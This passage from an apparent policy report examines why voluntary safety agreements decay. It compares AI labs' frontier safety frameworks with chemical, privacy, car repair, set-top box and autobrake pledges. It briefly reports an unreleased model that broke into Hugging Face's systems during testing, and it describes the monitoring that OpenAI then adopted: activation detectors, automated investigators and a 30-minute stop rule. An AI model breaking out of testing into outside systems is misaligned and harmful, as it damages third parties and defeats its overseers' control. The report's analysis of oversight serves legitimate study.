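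The critics also complained that a company blaming the lack of regulation should campaign harder for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since done so. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory government testing of models for cyber risks, biological risks, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's own policy no longer covers cyber risks.

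### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a beta version of its framework on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the framework created a group of advisers and a team to test for catastrophic risks. It also limited a model's development or deployment according to its risk, which was rated low, medium, high or critical.

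OpenAI released the second version 484 days later, on 15 April 2025. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. The new version kept only the High and Critical levels. A critique titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* conceded that the lower two had little effect, since every decent model was at least Medium and OpenAI could release Medium models, but regretted losing them as a way to see how fast models were moving up the levels.

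OpenAI also changed the risk categories in its framework, which now covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but no longer covered a model's ability to persuade people. The company added a clause that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had a similar exception at the time, so one such release by a third company could have allowed both to weaken their commitments.

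The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is better suited to agents than the White House pledge because it can cover an unreleased model working inside the company. It requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model at the High level, and during the development of a model at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

But according to the analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version did not specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical models. This resembles Anthropic's decision to leave ASL-4 blank, in that both companies defined a danger threshold before deciding what to do when a model reached it.

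On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. Both criteria describe an agent, so in this respect the threshold had not gone out of date.

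Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed that another of its unreleased models had, during testing, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced changes to the framework and to how it trains models.

Press reports described OpenAI's safety framework as obsolete. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI used milder language in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it promised to "evolve" the framework and take a broader approach that would build on it.

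The details support a reading between the two. The Critical threshold worked, but OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It mainly monitored models that staff were using and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. This monitoring did not cover the model that escaped because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

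Under the new rules, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the run. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a lot for a precaution, which suggests why a company might not have monitored everything from the start.

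No finished replacement for the framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026, almost twenty months after the last version. OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's practices by stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release. The new framework may be organised the same way.

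It is also unclear who will apply it. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025, in February and September. The September version added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, a risk similar to one OpenAI had removed from its own policy five months earlier. It also extended safety reviews, previously done mainly before public launches, to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research. All three companies have moved, in different ways, towards covering what their models do before release.

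### What the companies did when it mattered

A company can behave more carefully while its written safety policy gets weaker, or the reverse. On three occasions Anthropic or OpenAI made some sacrifice for safety, and the written policy played a different part in each.

In May 2025 Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into force as a precaution. It was not sure that its new model had crossed the threshold for helping with biological weapons, but it could no longer show that the model hadn't. The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the policy. This is the best evidence that an if-then promise can change what a company does, though Anthropic itself points out that this promise was feasible for the company to keep.

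OpenAI's response in August 2026 partly followed its framework, which required safeguards during development for a Critical model. The company stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security standard. Beyond Astra, it paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it did smaller ones to check how the models behaved. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

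The critic of the 2025 framework had understood Critical to mean that a developer should stop training, but in practice it meant stricter security and a short interruption. By 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI was explaining how it would make Astra available. That may have been a good decision, but because the framework had never specified the safeguards, the company was choosing the standard while trying to meet it.

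Anthropic's pause in November 2026 is the hardest case to explain as decay. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, for its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, which did not affect the models already on sale. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

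Version 3.4 did not clearly require Anthropic to pause. Its two promises to delay apply only to a model past the AI R&D threshold, and Amodei did not invoke them. He called the decision proactive and denied that a particular incident had prompted it. The pause came nine months after Anthropic deleted its promise to pause, which gives some support to those who said the company would use its new freedom responsibly. Anthropic had stated in version 3.1 that it might pause even when not required to.

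How much support the pause provides depends on what it cost Anthropic. The company's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose by about 7% after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors evidently didn't expect a six-week pause to do much harm. Anthropic also had reasons besides caution to announce something, because it was under heavy criticism and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares were listed. In April, thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself, but six weeks probably isn't enough to meet that condition.

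Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. This new voluntary commitment is aimed at AI systems that do research, but the company announced it in an essay by its chief executive instead of amending the policy.

Amodei said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Under version 1.0, outsiders could at least have compared Anthropic's safeguards with a published list before it resumed training. They have no such list for the January decision and must rely on the company's word that it is satisfied.

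## Is technological change the cause, or do competition and weaker regulatory pressure explain more?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. By then its models had become agents, it feared losing ground to less careful rivals, and the federal government had turned away from AI safety rules. Any of these could explain the change. A critic could add a fourth explanation, that the promise had always contained an exception and was never very strong. The same four explanations are possible in the older cases, and each predicts a different kind of failure.

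| Explanation | When the agreement fails | How it fails | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology outran the text | After products change, whatever the politics | Signatories stay and comply, but new products fall outside the text | Similar failures where technology stood still |
| The threat of regulation faded | Soon after legislators or regulators lose interest | Members leave, audits stop and nobody updates the text | An agreement that stays strong after the threat has gone |
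| Competitors who had not signed made the promise costly | When those competitors gain ground | The signatories most exposed to them leave or loosen their promises first | Failure in an industry where nearly everyone signed |
| The agreement was weak from the start | At no particular time | Members never behave differently from non-members | An early period when the agreement clearly changed behaviour |

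More than one of these explanations can apply to the same agreement, but they describe different problems. New technology mainly reduces the share of products the agreement covers, while a weaker threat of regulation mainly affects membership and compliance. An agreement that was weak from the start has not decayed.

### Promising enough to avoid a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models self-regulation as a way to pre-empt a law. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees their choice and decides whether to campaign for a stricter rule. If it campaigns, both sides lobby, and the result depends on how much each spends. The firms then produce and sell their goods.

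Suppose a new law would be worth $100 million to the public, and that organising and lobbying for it would cost $40 million. A campaign would leave the public $60 million better off, so a voluntary promise worth slightly more than that removes the reason to campaign. If the campaign would cost $70 million, a promise worth $30 million is enough. Once it would cost $100 million, the industry need not promise anything. (These figures are invented and leave out a complication in the model, which is that a promise also changes what a campaign could win.)

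The promise is therefore usually weaker than the law it prevents. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about lobbying, firms and the public are still both better off than if the firms had promised nothing and the public had fought for a law, partly because neither has to pay for a political fight.

A stronger threat of regulation doesn't always produce a stronger promise, however. If campaigning becomes very cheap, the promise needed to prevent a law may cost firms more than the law itself, so they stop trying to prevent it and lobby over its contents. Companies should promise most when a law is likely enough to worry them but they can still prevent it. This may help explain why the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) stopped enforcing its code in 2023 and the Future of Privacy Forum retired its student privacy pledge in 2025. State laws were spreading in both cases,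 so the threat of regulation had been carried out rather than faded.

The model assumes that companies can't reverse their voluntary cuts, for example because they have built cleaner equipment. It therefore predicts how strong a promise will be when companies make it, but doesn't by itself predict decay. To explain decay, the faded-threat explanation must also assume that companies can weaken their promises later. A code or a published policy is much easier to abandon than a factory. If the cost of a campaign rises from $40 million to $70 million after companies sign such a revisable promise, they can halve its value without provoking a campaign.

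Competition also matters in the model, even when every firm faces the same threat. Each firm would like to do nothing while the others cut enough pollution to keep the public from pushing for a law, so firms that can't coordinate sometimes fail to prevent a law they could have prevented together. They can still prevent it when a small cut from each firm is enough and each knows that the law would pass without its own.

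To test the idea, Maxwell and colleagues used American data on 17 toxic chemicals whose release no regulation limited at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers treated membership of conservation groups as a sign that a campaign would be easy to organise. States with higher membership had lower releases for each dollar of goods shipped, after the researchers allowed for differences in income, population and geography, and for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership.

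The evidence fits the theory but doesn't prove it. A law had forced companies to report their releases since 1987, and that could have shamed them into cleaning up even if they expected no new rules. Nobody had collected the figures before then, so Maxwell and colleagues could not compare pollution before and after reporting began. They also didn't measure the strength of any agreement, only pollution.

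### Responsible Care as a test

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is useful here because researchers could compare members with non-members. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, adopted it in October 1989, after the Bhopal accident in India killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. Members had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress.

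King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones. They based the weights on the size of spill that a company must report, which is one pound for a very dangerous chemical and 5,000 pounds for a fairly harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol. A pound of the first therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the second. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business that year, because a large pesticide factory will pollute more than a small soap factory however well its managers run it.

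The firms that joined tended to pollute more than their size and line of business would suggest, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster.

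Toxicity-weighted pollution fell by nearly half across the whole industry in those years. A trade association could have cited that fall as proof that its programme worked, and nobody could have shown otherwise without non-members to compare against.

Firms with the most to hide may also have had the most reason to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this selection bias. One of their methods predicted which firms would take part from their membership of the trade association before the programme existed. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant cut its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to nearly four years of average reductions.

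Technological change does not easily explain these results. The codes mostly require companies to have certain procedures, so a new chemical process would not put a plant in breach. The disappointing results also began in the programme's first few years, and they are consistent with an agreement that was weak from the start. King and Lenox suspect that it attracted firms that wanted to look responsible and gave them little reason to change, since the association had expelled nobody and no outsider had to check their reports.

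The nuclear power industry's own safety body had a government regulator behind it. It has twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Outside checks may not be enough without a regulator. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made independent certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after this change and found no clear effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found none on accidents either.

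Responsible Care may still have partly succeeded for the companies, if its purpose was to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical firm's accident did to other firms grew after a major industry crisis and fell once the programme existed.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may turn to weak voluntary schemes when political opposition makes an environmental tax impossible. In those cases, the threat of a tax was never credible, so it could not have faded later.

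### Which kind of legal pressure helps

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

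This complicates the idea that companies behave only when threatened. Threats may work well for getting companies to sign, while regular inspection does more to make them act on what they signed. A manager who signs to escape a penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed. But the study measured these plants' compliance with an existing law, so the results may not apply to a pledge that covers something no law regulates.

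Gellman and Dixon state the faded-threat explanation most bluntly. They argue that the industry built its privacy programmes quickly to satisfy regulators, then let them fade as the threat of regulation did. They write that the Federal Trade Commission's interest "waxed and waned with the political cycle". But they also blame rapid changes in the web, and they warn that if a code ever cut into profits, companies that stayed outside it could gain at the members' expense. They therefore accept three of the four explanations, and it is hard to separate the three using their history.

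### Comparing the dates

The order of events gives some evidence about the cause. If a promise weakened before a technology spread, the spread can't have caused the weakening, although companies may have expected the technology to spread.

| Agreement | Signed or begun | Technical shift | Legal threat | Failure or revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car repair memorandum | January 2014 | Wireless data spread gradually, reaching almost all new cars by model year 2023 | Fell in 2014, when repair groups agreed to oppose new state laws; rose with the November 2020 vote | New national commitment, July 2023 |
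| Voluntary outage reports | 1999 | Mobile phones already spreading | Present throughout; proposed rule in 2004 | Patchy reports during the trial; binding rule, August 2004 |
| Sharing mobile networks in disasters | 2016 | None that mattered | Rose after a run of disasters | Binding rule, 2022 |
| NAI privacy code | July 2000 | Phone advertising and tracking without cookies in use by 2007 | Fell after 2000, when Congress passed no law; rose from 2018 as states did | Most members gone by 2002; revised 2008; enforcement stopped July 2023 |
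| White House AI pledge | July 2023 | Agents in much wider use from 2025 | Federal pressure fell in January 2025; state and EU laws followed | Never updated for agents; gap clear by August 2026 |
| Anthropic's safety policy | September 2023 | As above | As above | Exception for rivals widened October 2024; pause promise dropped February 2026 |

Technology explains the car repair case best, but only combined with the agreement's weak wording. The clause excluding wirelessly sent data did harm only because cars began to send data that way, and without the clause, the promise of equal access would probably have covered the new data. Legal pressure better explains when the agreement was updated. The carmakers left the gap in place for nine years, then signed a broader commitment four months before voters in Maine were due to decide on a new law. There is no sign that carmakers outside the agreement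 played much part.

Participation in the outage trial was always too low for new technology to have eroded it much. The trial also counts against a simple version of the faded-threat explanation. Many companies didn't report during the trial, probably because of free-riding, even though the Federal Communications Commission could impose a binding rule and soon did. The promise to share networks in disasters was also weakened by missing signatories, although the technology had hardly changed.

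The NAI's early collapse came before the technical shift. Congress had failed to pass a law, as the explanation based on weaker regulatory pressure requires, but the dot-com crash would have removed some members whatever the government did. Competition may also have led some companies to become associates, which freed them from the code's rules.

AI agents are an important reason the White House AI pledge has decayed, but its wording limited tests to public releases from the beginning. Its legal backing then weakened. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) dates the fall in federal pressure to a January 2025 executive order that revoked the previous administration's AI safety requirements.

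The dates best separate the causes in Anthropic's case. It widened its exception for reckless rivals in October 2024, three months before that order and before agents came into wide use. Of the three outside causes, only competition fits this first step. The company's 2026 decision to drop the pause promise is harder to attribute to one cause, because all three had changed by then. According to GovAI, the company's main justification was a collective action problem among developers. thezvi considers press reports blaming competitive pressure oversimplified but not wrong.

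A company's stated reasons for dropping a promise deserve some suspicion, since blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting that the promise had become inconvenient. But Anthropic wrote the wider exception into its policy well before it cited rivals to defend dropping its promise, so that reason is less likely to be an excuse invented afterwards.

AI companies have also tended to weaken, remove or relocate safety commitments when they revise them. *Silent Revision* (2026) traces 306 material changes to existing commitments across twelve pairs of versions of companies' safety frameworks, and 230 of those changes (75%) were of this kind. The share falls to 48% if the 173 new commitments the companies added also count as changes. Where companies published an account of their changes, they left out 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

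*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. If companies were mainly adapting their policies to new technology, they would have little reason to keep quiet about it. This pattern therefore fits competition or weaker legal pressure somewhat better. Still, new technology can show that an old promise was unworkable, and the paper notes that a company may tighten its internal practice while it simplifies its public text.

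Signing up every rival might not remove the competitive pressure either. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed the White House accord of September 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models AI companies as contestants in a race, predicts that the accord won't slow them down and that even a voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold. It also predicts that if audits made safety research more productive, companies would race faster and lose roughly a quarter to a third of the gain. These predictions come from a model, and the accord is too new to test them.

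### When one cause produces another

New technology often brings new competitors. Phone advertising opened a market to companies that had never belonged to the NAI, and models with downloadable weights let firms that have signed no agreement build their own agents. In such cases it makes little sense to ask whether technology or competition weakened the agreements, because the technology weakened them partly by bringing in competitors.

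Technology can also weaken the legal threat. Regulators had clear power over telephone companies but not over broadband, so moving calls to the internet put some of the industry beyond a rule that officials could otherwise have extended. Weak legal pressure can in turn allow a promise to stay out of date after technology changes a company's products, because a company that expects no new law has less reason to update it.

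This last combination seems to fit the most cases. It also explains why people who agree on the facts can disagree about the cause. An engineer points to the technology because it opened the gap, while a political scientist looks for the reasons nobody closed it.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Six agreements are too few to estimate a general rate of decay, and all of them are American or centre on American companies. European governments have more often signed contracts with industry or kept a tax in reserve, so their agreements may fail for different reasons. King and Lenox warn that even their study of thousands of plants covers only one programme.

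People also tend to study an agreement after it has caused a dispute, whereas one that worked for twenty years produces no lawsuit or critical report. Selection also affects which industries write codes. Nash, writing for the National Academies, finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. Such industries may be especially likely to want a code for show, which would make self-regulation look worse than it would be in other industries. Missing records can also make self-regulation look better than it is, because some failed programmes leave none, as Gellman and Dixon acknowledge.

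The dates in the table are less certain than they look. Wireless data in cars and AI agents both spread over several years, so choosing an earlier or later year for the shift can make technology seem more or less important as a cause.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

A better study would start with a list of agreements drawn up when companies signed them, before anyone knew how they would turn out. It would follow each one for perhaps ten years, measuring coverage at fixed intervals along with the market share of companies that had not signed. It would then sort the agreements by whether the technology changed and whether the legal threat faded. With invented figures, the average fall in coverage might look like this:

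| | Threat held | Threat faded |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology stable** | 4 points | 30 points |
| **Technology changed** | 20 points | 55 points |

Here technological change alone adds 16 points to the loss (20 − 4), and a faded regulatory threat alone adds 26 (30 − 4). If the two effects added up, agreements that suffered both would lose 46 points (4 + 16 + 26). They lose 55, so the other 9 points come from the combination, for example because a faded threat removes the reason to update an outdated text. To isolate competition, the researchers would repeat the comparison separately for industries where outsiders gained market share and for those where they did not. They would also need to measure what each agreement achieved in its first year, because an agreement that never worked could otherwise be mistaken for one that held steady.

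Getting the data is the hard part. Researchers could study Responsible Care because a law required members and non-members to report their emissions in the same way. Gellman and Dixon doubt that anyone could count the companies that a privacy code ought to cover, and AI companies don't publish how much work their unreleased models do.

Car repair may offer a smaller test. To comply with the Massachusetts law, Subaru and Kia switched off the wireless systems in their Massachusetts cars from model year 2022, while similar cars elsewhere kept theirs. Buyers, dealers and garages in a neighbouring state are much the same, and the platform the law requires doesn't exist yet. As these cars come out of warranty, researchers could check whether owners whose cars send no data use independent garages more often. If they do, the wireless link is probably drawing customers to dealers. If not, the garages'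 trouble more likely comes from software prices and locks, which affect both groups of cars.

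## Which terms and institutions keep an agreement current?

The right remedy depends on how an agreement is losing coverage. Broader wording, for example, helps when a new technology falls outside the text, but it doesn't bind a company that never signed. Most remedies require signatories to spend money or give up control, which is one reason drafters leave them out.

### Seven remedies and what they cost

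A scope clause that names a function instead of a device can outlast a change in technology. For example, a promise to share the data that mechanics use to diagnose a car still applies when the car sends that data over a mobile network instead of a cable. A promise limited to data from the car's diagnostic port would not cover it. But the broader promise is harder to check, because only someone with access to the manufacturer's records can learn what data its engineers use, whereas anyone can plug a tool into the port and see whether it works.

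An earlier trigger covers products that companies use before releasing them. A duty to test could begin when staff first use a model, or it could recur every few months, as Anthropic's Risk Reports do. The company then pays to test many products that never reach a customer. Outsiders also find compliance harder to check, because they can see when a model is released but not when staff first use it.

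Fixed review dates take little effort and give the parties a regular chance to replace outdated tests and thresholds. But if the parties disagree, the old text stays in force. The two sides of the car repair memorandum agreed to meet at least twice a year, but none of their meetings removed the telematics exclusion.

An expiry date changes what happens when nobody agrees. Suppose an agreement is worth $50 million a year to carmakers because it keeps a law away, and extending it to wireless data would cost them $20 million. Without an expiry date they can refuse the extension and keep the whole $50 million. With one, they have to choose between $30 million and nothing, so they should accept. (The figures are invented.)

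An expiry date only helps to update the agreement if the garages would let it lapse. They might if they could then get a law passed. If they couldn't, even the old terms would be better than nothing, and the carmakers could hold out for renewal without changes. An expiry date therefore needs the threat of a law, and without one it may just give signatories a convenient way to leave.

An independent administrator can measure compliance. If its job includes counting products the agreement doesn't cover, it can also notice when coverage shrinks. The companies it checks usually pay it, which gives it a reason to go easy on them.

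New entrants are the hardest problem for a purely voluntary agreement, since it can't bind a company that hasn't accepted it. Signatories can sometimes come close to binding outsiders by using their buying power. If every large cable company buys only efficient equipment, a manufacturer that never signed has to make it too in order to sell to them. But competitors who jointly refuse to deal with outsiders may break competition law, and rules written by large firms can be expensive for small firms to follow.

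A legal backstop can apply to companies that refuse to sign, and it gives signatories a reason to accept updates. Creating one takes political effort, and the law can also go out of date.

Drafters can ease the trade-off between wording that lasts and wording that can be checked by stating a broad duty in the main clause and listing the current year's tests in an annex, which an administrator can replace without reopening the whole agreement. It is harder to make an agreement easy to update without also making it easy to weaken. Drafters could require more notice or outside approval for changes that weaken the text, but someone would then have to classify each change, which is difficult when a revision strengthens one part and weakens another, as several of Anthropic's did.

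### The set-top box agreement

American cable and satellite companies have used several of these remedies for more than a decade. Their agreement on set-top boxes, the devices that decode pay television, took effect on 1 January 2013 with a five-year term, according to the trade publication Cablefax. The first signatories included Comcast, DIRECTV and Verizon, along with manufacturers such as Cisco and Motorola.

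The signatories to the set-top box agreement commit to buying boxes that meet energy-use limits, which they tighten over time. Next TV's *NCTA, CTA Renew Set-Top Energy Savings Agreement* reported one renewal that ran to the end of 2025 and tightened the limits from 2023. The agreement now runs through 2028. Because each term expires, the parties must regularly decide whether the old limits are still worth keeping.

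They also pay for outside checks. An administrator audits the companies' purchase records every year, and a laboratory tests some of the boxes. *Voluntary Agreements Deliver Strong Energy-Efficiency Results* reports that in 2025 all of the signatories' new boxes met the required levels and no tested model used more energy than its maker had reported. It was published by NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, but the figures come from reports by the administrator, Evergreen Economics. The administrator is not fully independent of the companies. D&R International, an earlier administrator, wrote *Voluntary Agreement for Ongoing Improvement to the Energy Efficiency of Set-Top Boxes* (2014) on behalf of the agreement's steering committee. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, which campaigns for lower energy use, also takes part in the agreement.

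The total energy used by American set-top boxes fell about 79%, from 32 terawatt-hours in 2012 to 6.8 in 2025. The agreement doesn't account for all of this drop, because many households gave up their boxes. By 2021 energy use was down 57%, and there were nearly a third fewer boxes, according to Next TV's *Set-Top Energy Use Cut by More Than Half in Past Decade*. If both figures cover the same period, energy use per box fell by about 35% (0.43 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.64).

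The industry's estimate that consumers saved $4.36 billion in 2025 has the same problem. It compares actual energy use with what it would have been if both the power and the number of boxes had stayed at 2012 levels, so a cancelled cable subscription counts as a saving. There is also no comparison group to show how much boxes would have improved without the agreement.

The agreement's signatories serve 96% of the American pay-TV market, according to CableLabs, the industry's research organisation. But its energy levels apply to the boxes that signatories buy, and people increasingly watch television through apps on devices they bought themselves. So the agreement has kept its coverage if it was meant to limit the energy used by pay-TV boxes, but has lost some if it was meant to limit the energy used to watch television.

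The drafters anticipated the move from set-top boxes to apps. *Set Top Box US Voluntary Agreement to improve energy efficiency 2018* (2022) requires the television companies to report every year on how available their apps are and how much people use them. These reports let everyone see how quickly set-top box use is declining, although the clause doesn't extend the energy levels to smart TVs. Few of the other agreements provided this information. European companies ended a similar agreement, first written in 2009, after deciding that changes in the video market had made it largely irrelevant.

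A sister agreement on modems and routers is a clearer case of deliberate extension. In 2025 its parties added fixed wireless access (home internet delivered over a mobile network), and T-Mobile joined. The agreement then covered about 102.8 million home subscriptions, or 88% of the market, up nearly 13% from the number of subscriptions covered the year before. If the extension accounted for the whole increase, coverage would have been about 78% of the market without it.

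The router agreement's headline result is that the power new devices use relative to their speed has fallen by 91% since 2015. A router that uses as much electricity as its predecessor but is ten times faster would score a 90% improvement, so this figure alone doesn't show that routers use less electricity.

These agreements had some advantages that an AI pledge lacks. A laboratory can measure a box's energy use with a meter, so the parties could tighten the levels without first arguing about how to define energy use. A few large companies buy most of the boxes, and saving electricity doesn't stop anyone from selling television service.

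### The automatic braking pledge

In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, negotiated the pledge with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. At least 95% of each company's cars and light trucks had to have the system by the production year that ended in August 2023.

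All twenty automakers met the target, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). The deadline seems to have mattered, since in the final year General Motors raised the share of its light-duty vehicles with autobrake from 73% to 98%, Porsche from 70% to 96% and Maserati from 71% to 96%. The deadline for trucks between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds was two years later, and in 2023 only 6% of General Motors' trucks in that range had autobrake.

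The pledge also had a measurable standard. A car passed if it slowed by at least 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car could therefore pass by slowing from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the obstacle. That braking would still be well worth having, because crash energy rises with the square of speed and the impact would have 36% of the energy of one at 25 mph. Many systems could detect pedestrians, but IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* notes that the pledge didn't require this.

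The threshold became easier to meet as the equipment improved, and nobody raised it. The pledge set no further target, and a company that reached the existing one didn't have to report again. IIHS kept pressing carmakers to improve by adding harder tests to its own safety awards. It included a night-time pedestrian test in 2023 and planned a higher-speed test for the following year. An outside rating is a useful supplement to a pledge because the organisation that gives the award can raise the standard without the carmakers' permission.

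In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to write a binding standard, which the agency issued in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that new cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimates that full compliance would prevent at least 360 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries each year.

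| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speed for the main tests | 12 and 25 mph | Up to 62 mph |
| Result required | Slow down by 5 or 10 mph | Avoid the vehicle ahead |
| Pedestrians | Not included | Day and night |
| Vehicles | 95% of each maker's production | All new light vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
| Deadline for major makers | August 2023 for most vehicles | September 2029, possibly 2031 |

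No one has had to comply with the rule yet. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which also sued over the Massachusetts repair law, challenged it in court in January 2025, and the court suspended the case while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending the deadline for major carmakers to September 2031, but the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts that change.

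NHTSA says in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and that cars from model year 2025 still struggled at high speed and in poor light. The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the two-year delay unnecessary. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the group found the delay especially odd because the same department is hurrying to approve driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

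This case offers evidence for both sides of the debate about voluntary agreements. The pledge put a useful device in nearly every new car at least six years before any law required it. But the pledge's threshold was low, and Congress had to require a higher one. The law is not obviously better at keeping pace with the technology, either. The pledge became easier to meet as the technology improved, while the rule, if NHTSA is right, required more than the technology could do.

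### How the new AI laws use companies' own policies

Legislators have so far mostly required AI developers to write a policy and follow it, rather than setting safety thresholds themselves as NHTSA did for brakes. California imposed this requirement in 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

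Both laws put their main duties on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the New York act as quoted by the law firm Davis Polk. This makes a voluntary promise a legal duty, even though the company chose most of the content.

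A company can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that it meets its duties under the EU AI Act. The European column below relies on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company explains how it complies with these rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | The framework | The framework | A summary of the framework |
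| Following | A legal duty | A legal duty | OpenAI will write a plan to correct any failure to adhere |
| Reviewing | At least once a year | Once a year | OpenAI assesses its framework at least once a year |
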